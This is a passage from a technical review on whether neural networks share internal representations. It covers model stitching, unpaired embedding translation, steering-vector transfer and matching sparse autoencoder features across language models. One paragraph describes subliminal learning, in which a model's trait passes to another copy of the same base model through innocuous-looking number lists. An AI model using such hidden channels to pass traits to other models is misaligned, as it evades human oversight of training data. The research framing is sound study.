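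They expected two networks with very different internal representations to fail this test. They connected passing it to what they called the Anna Karenina hypothesis, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, which holds that all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations.

*Model Stitching*, a follow-up to their work, extended the method to layers of different shapes and gave an early sign that the test might be too easy. It found that small image networks could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed into a much earlier layer of another, although few people would claim that those two layers represent the same things.

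### What a successful stitch can hide

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the method on networks known to rely on different information. They trained one network to name handwritten digits and another to name the colour of the background, using images that paired digits and colours at random. They then trained stitches on images in which each digit had its own background colour, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on. At every layer they tried, the colour network worked as a sender for the digit network, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

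The colour network might still have passed on the shape of the digit without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour into one trained on grey digits, and used only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The combination sorted the colours into the ten digit classes with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on real digits. They then replaced the colour network with ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to get 6,000 "activations" per class, which stitched just as well.

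The same thing happened with larger networks, though only at later layers:

| What they stitched | Accuracy, earliest join | Accuracy, last join | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into a photograph classifier | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Photograph classifier into a birdsong classifier | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form clear clusters, whatever the clusters represent. When they added more noise to the made-up activations, accuracy dropped. A little algebra supports this explanation. Suppose the sender's activations for class c lie close to a centre m_c, and the receiver's lie close to t_c. The stitch then only has to satisfy

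W m_c + b = t_c

once for each class. If there are no more classes than dimensions, a suitable W and b nearly always exist, and they exist for any pairing of the sender's clusters with the receiver's. Smith and colleagues even stitched networks to themselves with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked too, especially in the later layers.

A stitch trained on a few class labels therefore tests little more than whether the sender separates the classes. This is a test of recoverable information, the weakest of the five tests of sharing described in the first section. Failure is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good map.

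A stricter version requires the map to reproduce activations as well as correct answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training the map on labels or on the receiver's outputs is too loose, while matching activations directly at the join is too strict, because it penalises differences that have no effect on the receiver's later layers. It proposes instead that the combined network should have to reproduce the receiver's activations from the join up to the last hidden layer.

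*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that Smith and colleagues got their results because ordinary stitching ignores invariances, which are changes to an input that don't affect a network. Here, changing the digit doesn't affect the colour network, and the same is true of the digit network when the colour changes. Images in which the digit and colour don't match would reveal this, but the original test set contained no such images.

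*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests another useful control, which is to stitch from an untrained network to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. The paper also shows that kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, bounds the error after stitching. High similarity therefore implies that stitching can work, but stitching can also work when similarity is low. In our example, a stitch recovers every score exactly although the CKA is only 0.30.

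### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

A stitch needs separate training for each pair of networks. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations to avoid this. The researchers choose some items as anchors, run them through both networks, and describe every other item by how similar it is to each anchor. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares the anchors to landmarks on a map, where you can work out your location if you know how close you are to enough of them.

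If E(z) is a network's vector for item z, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of z is

r(z) = [cos(E(z), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(z), E(aₖ))].

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose the anchors are a kettle and a bus, and we want to describe a cup in three networks. Rotating the first network's vectors by 90° and doubling their length gives the second network's vectors. Multiplying the first network's vectors by A, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), gives the third network's vectors.

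| Network | Kettle | Bus | Cup | Relative representation of cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Second | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Third | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2.2, 1.4) | (0.99, 0.98) |

The first two networks give the cup the same relative representation, although none of their coordinates match. The third gives it a different one, because A changes angles. Relative representations therefore work only to the extent that networks share angles between vectors, which is more than a linear map requires. Someone must also supply the anchors, so that we know which vector in one network corresponds to which in the other.

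### Translation without paired texts

A text embedding model turns a text into a single vector, and similar texts get similar vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to translate vectors from one such model to another without using any text that both had processed. They call the idea behind this the strong Platonic representation hypothesis. It claims that networks with the same objective and the same kind of input, but different architectures and training data, share enough structure for a translation between them to be learned without known pairs of matching vectors.

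Their method, vec2vec, has three parts. An input adapter for each model (A₁ or A₂) carries its vectors into a shared space, a network T common to both models processes them there, and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂) carries them back out. A vector x from the first model becomes

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

in the second. F₂ does the same in the other direction. All the parts are small nonlinear networks.

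Without pairs, nobody can tell the translator how far it is from the right answer. Jha and colleagues train it on four indirect requirements instead:

- Indistinguishability. A second set of networks, called discriminators, learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible. Further discriminators do the same in the shared space.
- Reconstruction. A vector that goes into the shared space and straight back to its own model should come back unchanged: B₁(T(A₁(x))) ≈ x.
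- Cycle consistency. A vector that goes to the other model and back should also come back unchanged: F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x.
- Preservation of the vector space. The dot products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

These requirements complement one another. A translator that mapped texts on cooking to the region for texts on football, and then mapped them back, would be perfectly cycle consistent, but it would usually change how similar those texts are to texts on other topics.

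Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They tested it on other passages in batches of 8,192. For each translated vector, they ranked the target model's real vectors by closeness to it and recorded the rank of the correct one. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096.

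The main test used five models in all 20 directions. GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on a network called BERT, GTR is built on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. Some results, with CLIP added for comparison:

| Direction | Average cosine with correct vector | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 2.88 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 2.56 |
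| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 |
| CLIP to Granite | 0.74 | 72% | 4.46 |
| Granite to CLIP | 0.78 | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

Six of the 20 directions provide little evidence because they are between the three models built on BERT, where the nearest vector was the correct one at least 99% of the time without any translation. In the other 14 directions, the untranslated vectors did no better than guessing, while vec2vec ranked the correct vector first in 82–100% of cases. That is strong evidence, since the translator had no labels or pairs showing which vectors matched.

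The cosines are much weaker evidence than they look, because even a wrong match has a high cosine if all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction. Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with optimal transport, a method for finding the best overall assignment between two sets of points, and even gave optimal transport the set of correct targets to choose from. From Granite to GTE, it reached a cosine of 0.85, almost the same as vec2vec's 0.87, but it almost never found the correct text, while vec2vec did so 95% of the time.

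The method has clear limits. When it translated vectors into the space of CLIP, which learned partly from images, it ranked the correct vector first in 35% of cases at best. On medical records, which contain many words that are rare in Wikipedia, the rate varied from 1% to 100% depending on the models. On tweets it was 53–100%, but with only 800 candidates. For translation from GTE to GTR, the rate fell from 91% to zero when any one of the cycle requirement, the preservation requirement or the discriminators in the shared space was removed. The method also needs enough data. The translator found 81% of the matches with 50,000 GTE vectors, but only 1% with 10,000.

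Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts, but someone who really had no pairs would find it hard to tell which attempt was best.

### Finding the rotation

vec2vec can bend the space, so its success doesn't show that the translation is simple. Dar's mini-vec2vec restricts it to a linear map that is close to a rotation, and finds that map without discriminators. It first centres the vectors of each model around their average and gives them all the same length. It then groups them into 20 clusters per model and has to work out which clusters belong together.

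To see how this is possible, suppose there are three clusters in each model. In the first they contain texts on cooking, gardening and finance, with cosines of 0.8 for cooking and gardening, 0.3 for cooking and finance, and 0.1 for gardening and finance. In the second model we only know the clusters as P, Q and R, with cosines of 0.1 for P and Q, 0.35 for P and R, and 0.75 for Q and R. The closest pair must be cooking and gardening, so P is finance. R is closer to P than Q is, so R is cooking and Q is gardening. In general, the method looks for the pairing π that maximises

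Σᵢⱼ S₁(i, j) · S₂(π(i), π(j)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the tables of cosines between clusters. In the example, the pairing above gives 0.715 for the three pairs, and every other pairing gives less.

This step often goes wrong, so Dar repeats it 30 times with new clusters and combines the results. The matched clusters then serve as anchors for giving each text a relative representation. Texts in the other model with similar relative representations provide a rough partner for that text. The method calculates the best rotation from these partners, applies it, finds better partners, and repeats.

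On the same 20 directions, mini-vec2vec ranked the correct text first in 96–100% of cases. It needed 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed two million sentences and one to seven days on a graphics processor. Only one pair, GTR and GTE, needed a different setting (30 clusters), and its occasional failures still ranked the correct text first about 90% of the time. So the translation between these models is close to a rotation, which can be found from the shape of the two clouds of points alone.

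### Exact matches and inexact distances

A perfect rotation would preserve every distance, which seems to conflict with the finding that networks agree on neighbours much more than on exact distances. The cosines in Dar's experiments resolve most of this conflict because they show an imperfect match. They were only 0.49 to 0.71 after the last step, and they aren't inflated like those of vec2vec because Dar removes the average vector first.

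A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53°. Even with the best scaling, the translated vector accounts for only 0.6², or 36%, of the squared length of the correct one, which makes it a poor copy. But two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of these embeddings, nearly always have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. The correct text can therefore be 53° away and still be by far the closest of 8,192 candidates. Real texts aren't random, so some wrong candidates will be closer than random directions would be, but evidently not many.

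A translation method can therefore find the correct text despite large errors in distance. Some of the remaining 64% might still be shared in a less rigid way, since a linear map fitted on known pairs can stretch the space and might recover more of it. The experiments also cover only one kind of input. Translation between pictures and text should be much harder, because vision and language models agree much less on which items are close neighbours in large collections.

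### From pictures to captions without pairs

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) attempted that in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*. Their method, GeoWarP, also matches clusters first, choosing the pairing with the highest CKA. It then alternates between assigning each image to a caption using the current rotation and calculating the best rotation for those assignments. The training images and captions come from separate sets, so no image's own caption is in the training data.

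The score is the share of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the true match does, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect translation gives 0. Over 21 combinations of seven vision models and three language models, GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223, while vec2vec was generally close to guessing. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. In a search for the right caption among 1,000, about 154 wrong ones would rank ahead of it with GeoWarP, and fewer than one with CLIP.

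This translation is coarse but meaningful. With no labels or captioned images, GeoWarP classified an average of 47.4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Its images and captions came from the same collection of everyday scenes, which may have made the two clouds of points unusually alike. When Schnaus and colleagues took the captions from another collection, the average score worsened from 0.154 to 0.236, which is still far better than guessing.

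They also reran the translation between text models and got an average of 0.41 for vec2vec, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and less than 0.0001 for GeoWarP. The vec2vec figure is an average over several training runs, whereas Jha and colleagues reported their best run. The average better reflects what someone without pairs to check the result can expect.

GeoWarP translated better between models that were more similar by CKA. Across pairs of models from fields including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, CKA explained 69% of the variation in success. This is some support for CKA, which looked unreliable after calibration. GeoWarP uses CKA to match its clusters, so part of the relationship is built in, but the other similarity scores that Schnaus and colleagues tried on vision and language models also predicted success. All of these scores require paired data, so one can't yet use them to predict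 whether translation without such data will work.

A few known pairs help a lot. With DINOv2 and a large language model, GeoWarP with 20 pairs or fewer had an error at least 14 times lower than the best competing method. Most competitors needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none. This is consistent with the idea that the two models already share a coarse geometry and the pairs mainly determine the details.

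### Moving a concept and using it

Finding the right vector shows that two models arrange their inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't require the receiving model to use the result. The fifth test of sharing is stricter because changing the matched concept must have the same effect in both models. Steering vectors are one way to test this.

To obtain a steering vector for happiness, we give a model pairs of prompts, such as instructions to act happy and to act sad, and record its activations for each. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired activations, or the main direction in which those differences vary. Adding it to the activations while the model writes makes the text more cheerful. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took such vectors from one model and used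 them in another.

They ran the same n texts through both models and put the activations in two tables, X for the source and Y for the target. They then found the matrix T that minimises ‖Y − XT‖, and added vT to the target's activations, where v is the source's steering vector. Another language model rated how strongly the resulting texts expressed the emotion, from 0 to 10:

| Emotion and target model | No steering | Target's own vector | Vectors from the two other models |
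|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16, 8.92 |
| Happiness, Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32, 7.66 |
| Happiness, Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34, 7.72 |
| Fear, Llama 2 | 5.74 | 7.26 | 8.84, 7.96 |
| Fear, Qwen2 | 3.20 | 6.26 | 7.22, 9.20 |
| Fear, Llama 3.1 | 4.86 | 9.28 | 8.54, 8.44 |

The borrowed vectors had a clear effect in every case, and in most cases a larger one than the target model's own vectors. This doesn't show that borrowed vectors are better, because Huang and colleagues chose the steering strength by hand for each emotion, and strength strongly affects the scores.

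A more serious problem is that they fitted T on the same kind of texts that define the emotion. These models have several thousand neurons per layer. If there are fewer texts than neurons, some T will normally satisfy XT = Y exactly, whatever numbers Y contains. Since v is a weighted sum of differences between rows of X, vT is the same weighted sum of differences between rows of Y. If the weighted sum is a plain average, vT is the target's own steering vector. The transfer would therefore succeed between any two models that can be steered towards happiness, even if their geometries had nothing in common.

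A stronger test is therefore to fit T on the texts for one concept and use it to transfer another. Huang and colleagues report that this works too, so one matrix serves several concepts. They also steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with vectors from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Both findings suggest that the models are related in a way that goes beyond any single concept.

The study's results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are less informative than those for some other concepts because there was hardly any effect to transfer. Llama 2's own vector raised the probability of a sycophantic answer only from 69.2% to 70.1%, and the vectors taken from other models raised it to 70.0% and 70.2%.

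In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learn their translation from general text, which avoids fitting it to one concept. They connect the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model with two maps, one in each direction. Each map consists of a matrix and a constant shift, and is trained to predict one model's activations from the other's and to undo the other map.

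They first used the maps as ordinary stitches and measured how well the combined model predicted the next token, with lower numbers being better:

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When a linear translation connects the early layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the combined model predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small does. This is a much harder test than sorting inputs into ten classes, because the model has to choose among some 50,000 tokens each time. But none of the combinations comes close to the larger model, and the first layers of the small Gemma followed by the later layers of the large one do worse than either model alone. The linear translation clearly loses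 something that these models use.

Chen and colleagues tested whether they could transfer steering vectors that change the language in which a model replies. They subtracted the smaller Gemma's average activations on English text from those on, for example, German text, then mapped the resulting vector to the larger Gemma. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. Both models come from one family and have similar training data, and the language of a text is an obvious property. If even this transfers unreliably, we shouldn't assume that a good overall map will transfer every individual concept.

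Probes transferred more reliably. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and applied them to translated activations from the 160-million-parameter model. On average over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. This fits the distinction between detecting a concept and acting on it, since a probe only requires the concept to be recoverable.

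They also transferred whole SAEs by translating the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applying the smaller model's SAE, and translating the result back. Because the translations are linear apart from a shift, one can multiply them into the SAE's own weights to get a new SAE for the larger model. This SAE did better than chance but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model from the start, partly because it can only describe as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Using it as a starting point for further training reduced the computation needed to reach a high quality by 30–50%. Many of its features were apparently close to useful ones in the larger model but needed adjusting.

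### A trait that depends on the shared starting point

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between models but depends on their having the same origin. They gave a model a preference, such as one for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers unrelated to animals. When they trained another copy of the same base model on these numbers, it came to prefer owls too. When they trained a different base model on them, the preference mostly failed to appear.

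The two models in the failed transfers may both have a concept of an owl. The numbers contain a faint trace of how the first model's weights changed, and this trace affects another model in the same way only if that model started from the same weights. Steering with a borrowed vector differs because researchers translate the vector first. The failure is therefore what we would expect if models share concepts but store them in different coordinates, so it is not evidence against shared concepts. It does show that one model can influence another without using any representation the two have in common.

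### Agreement in representation without agreement in reasoning

Models that share a concept may still use it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares language models' representations with their performance on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, grouped by how many of 14 models solved them. Representations were more similar across models on the hardest problems, with an average centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.897, than on the easiest, with an average of 0.830. Agreement on nearest neighbours showed the same pattern, as did a comparison of two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

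Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas science questions can be answered in many ways. The paper notes that this explanation was developed after the results were known.

The paper proposes that the general pattern arises from attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different words. On hard problems, the models spread their attention more evenly. This brings their activations closer to a plain average of the input, which would look similar in any model. In the six models tested, difficulty correlated moderately with how evenly attention was spread (0.41 to 0.48), but nobody has yet changed the attention to see whether the similarity changes too.

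These CKA scores mean little in absolute terms, because the paper didn't calibrate them and the chance level is high with only about 200 problems in each group. But the groups were similar in size, so chance can't easily explain the difference between their scores. The finding that models can be most alike on problems they fail is probably real, at least outside mathematics.

The paper also splits each model at the layer where a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. The average CKA between models is 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that models encode a problem similarly but solve it differently.

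This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of score. CKA can fall when one space is a stretched version of the other, and the last hidden layers of two models with identical predictions can differ in exactly this way. Roeder and colleagues had found GPT-2 models most alike at the last hidden layer, using a score that ignores stretching. To show that the later layers contain different information, one would have to fit a linear map between them and find that it fails on new problems.

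Finally, the paper tests whether models share information about the correctness of their answers and whether they use it. Probes trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly were 66% accurate on other models. Removing the directions these probes relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. The researchers infer that the models share this information without using it.

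But always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the probes had found little information. If they missed the directions that matter, removing the ones they found would change few answers even in a model that always relies on such information. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the models reason differently. A better test would start with a direction shown to change one model's reasoning, translate it with a map fitted on unrelated text, and check whether it changes the other model's reasoning in the same way.

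## Matching individual features across models

A rotation can line up two models' clouds of points even if no neuron in the first model has a counterpart in the second. The fourth of the five tests of sharing requires one-to-one matches between units. The result depends on what counts as a unit, and researchers began with neurons.

### From neurons to SAE features

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained several copies of an image classifier from different random starts and paired the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly. Some neurons had a clear partner in other copies, and others had none. They also found small groups of neurons that spanned the same subspace in different copies, although the individual neurons did not match.

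Dravid and colleagues reported in 2023 that image classifiers and image generators share some neurons, which they called Rosetta neurons. The shared fraction seems to be small in language models. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random initializations and found that only 1–5% of neurons were consistently active on the same inputs across models.

Superposition would explain why neurons often don't match across models, since two models could have the same concepts and spread them over their neurons differently. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo this mixing. If the models share concepts, their SAE features should match much more often than their neurons do.

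### Pairing features after training

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on pairs of related language models, such as the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They mostly used SAEs that other groups had trained separately on each model. They ran the same text through both models and then took four steps:

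1. For each feature in the first SAE, find the feature in the second whose activation correlates most strongly with it across tokens.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, line breaks or padding, and pairs whose five top tokens have no keyword in common.
3. Remove pairings in which several features share one partner.
4. Put the directions of the remaining features into two tables, with partners in the same row, and compare the tables using SVCCA and RSA.

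Each row here is a feature, whereas the similarity measurements described earlier used one row per input. The scores therefore measure whether features that match one by one are also arranged in the same way in both models. The first step compares activations token by token, so both models need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Typically, only about 20% of the pairs passed the filters. SVCCA showed that these features were arranged very similarly in the best-matching layers. Layer 11 of the smaller Gemma 2 and layer 21 of the larger one scored 0.70, while random pairings of the same features scored 0.009. The RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, though still far above the 0.0004 for random pairings. This is probably partly because RSA is affected by stretching, which SVCCA ignores. Another reason is that most features in a large space are nearly perpendicular,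 so the distances between them are almost equal and tiny differences determine their order.

Middle layers matched best. Early layers scored much lower, late layers somewhat lower, and the first layer of each model showed no significant similarity to any layer of the other. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features on the same topic. These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of layers in each of two model pairs:

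| Topic | Pythia 70M and 160M | Random pairing | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

All of these differ significantly from random pairing except countries in the Gemma models, where only 21 features were left. The order of the topics varies between the two pairs of models, with people and roles tied for last in one and first in the other, so I would not conclude much from which topics models share best.

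Random pairing is also a weak baseline. The filters had already removed pairs with no keyword in common, and pairing two features that both respond to "Monday" will preserve more structure than pairing a "Monday" feature with an "anger" feature. A stricter control used an SAE trained on a version of Pythia 70M with random weights. Such SAEs can have features that people find interpretable, mostly ones that respond to a particular token, so some matches might come from the text alone. When Lan and colleagues compared this SAE with one trained on the real Pythia, only 1% of pairs survived the filters, and their similarity was very low. But the SAEs trained for these tests were poor, and even between trained models only 2–4% of pairs survived, so the contrast is smaller than it first appears.

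The main result is therefore that the matching features are arranged similarly in both models. The other 80% could be concepts that only one model has, or concepts that both models have but the two SAEs divided up differently. To tell these apart, we need to know how well two SAEs trained on the same model match each other.

### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

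Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.85 with B₁ and 0.2 with B₂. Both A₁ and A₂ are closest to B₁. The algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.65, because the other pairing gives only 1.1. Each SAE feature has one direction in the encoder, which detects it, and another in the decoder, which adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder and decoder directions separately and counted a feature as shared if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

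By this definition, only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger test, using SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The two SAEs in each test described the same activations, so none of the mismatch can come from differences between models.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features reappear reliably and others hardly ever do, with the most frequently active features tending to reappear and the rarest tending not to.

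Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.10, whereas two features for adverbs such as "often" had a similarity of 0.97. An SAE can therefore miss an interpretable feature that another SAE of the same model finds.

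The overlap also depends on the SAE's design and training. It fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. SAEs with the λ‖z‖₁ penalty described in the first section overlapped more than the newer TopK kind, which keeps the k most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of the older kind, with fewer features, found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different seeds shared more than 90% of their features.

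A shared seed can make matching look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 SAEs from this collection. The shared seed probably matters little for models of different widths, but it may have improved the matches when they compared a model with its own fine-tuned version.

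### Why the same feature can fail to appear twice

Suppose a model uses a plane in its activation space for several related concepts. An SAE needs three directions, for example at 0°, 120° and 240°, to reach every point of the plane by adding positive amounts of them. Any point lies between two of the directions, so two active features are enough. Another SAE might use 60°, 180° and 300° instead. Both SAEs describe the same plane equally well, but each direction in the second is 60° from the nearest one in the first. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so none of the features counts as shared.

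*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reproduces this effect with artificial data whose true features are known. Of 100 features, 80 had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The paper argues that many unstable features in real SAEs also come from an arbitrary choice of directions within a small subspace that is itself reproducible. Li and colleagues had seen something similar with groups of neurons.

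Too little training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same two criteria as Paulo and Belrose, but reported them separately:

| SAE type | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
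|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

All of these SAEs reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference SAE did, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that two SAEs have found the same features. A failed match is weak evidence about the models unless both SAEs are well trained.

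Even the stricter column may overstate how well features match. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and in two of them both features have the same position in their dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. One of these pairs matches a feature for the word "average" and statistical expressions with a feature for mathematical formatting and code. These two may have been matched only because they started as the same random vector.

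Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of the same data should agree if (1) both minimise the same loss, (2) both have enough data for the measured loss to approach its true average, (3) training reaches the minimum, and (4) there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between SAEs to a failure of the third condition, since the loss of an SAE has many local minima where training can get stuck. In the example of the plane, the fourth condition fails because both sets of directions are equally good.

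*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) matched features between SAEs trained separately on four language models. A typical feature had a correlation of 0.45 with its best match in another model, compared with 0.77 when the two SAEs were trained on the same model with different seeds. SAE training therefore accounts for some of the mismatch between models, but matching across models is clearly worse than matching across seeds. The models may have different concepts, or small differences between their activations may be enough to push the SAEs towards different, equally good dictionaries. If the second explanation is right, it should be possible to find one dictionary that suits all the models by training on them together.

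### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the first tool of this kind for language models. It takes the activations of several models on the same text and turns them into one shared list of features. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's activations from the list. If a feature's decoder vector is long for one model and almost zero for another, researchers treat the feature as belonging only to the first. They have mostly used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version.

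A crosscoder needs all its models running because each contributes to the features. The universal SAE, which Thasarathan and colleagues developed for image models, avoids this. In each training step, it computes features from one randomly chosen model and uses them to reconstruct the activations of all the models. SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, gives each model its own encoder but adds up the encoders' outputs to choose a common set of active features.

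Ognev and colleagues combined and extended these ideas in SharedSAE, which has a single dictionary of 32,768 features for Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. These models come from four developers and use different tokenizers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share the feature numbering, so feature 8319 is meant to be the same feature in all of them.

The first difficulty is finding corresponding activations, because models split text into tokens differently. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as one token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program runs all four tokenizers through the text together. When their pieces differ, it repeatedly adds a token to the shortest piece until all four contain the same text, then records each model's activation at the last token of its piece. Of the 4 million pieces, 93% needed only one token from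 each model. The few failures were mostly in scripts such as Khmer, where some tokenizers split a single character into several tokens.

Next, the models have to agree on which 128 features are active. Simply adding up their activations would be unfair, because typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand between models. In a test without any correction, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. SharedSAE therefore divides each model's list of feature activations by its length before adding. Suppose there are three features, only one may be active, and two models have these activations:

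| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 303 | 400 |
| Sum after dividing by length (5 and 500) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The plain sum selects feature 3, which the first model doesn't use. After the correction, it selects feature 2, which both models use. The division affects only the vote, so each model keeps its original activations for the selected features.

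The training loss then has two main parts:

(average of E(m→m) over all models) + (average of E(m→m′) over all pairs of different models).

E(m→m′) is the error when model m′'s decoder reconstructs m′'s activations from model m's features, relative to the size of those activations. The first part of the loss is the usual SAE loss. The second part, cross-reconstruction, requires feature 8319 to have similar relative strength in every model, because otherwise one model's features would be useless to another model's decoder. Before decoding, the method rescales m's features to the overall size that m′'s features would have.

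In half of the training steps, SharedSAE uses one randomly chosen model to select the active features for all four. This prepares it for ordinary use, when someone wants to study one model without running the other three.

### How well one dictionary fits four models

Ognev and colleagues measured the share of the variance in each model's activations that the reconstruction explains. For comparison, they trained a dedicated SAE on each model, and trained the earlier methods on the same text:

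| Method | Own activations, average of four models | Gemma only | Another model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | – |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.663 |
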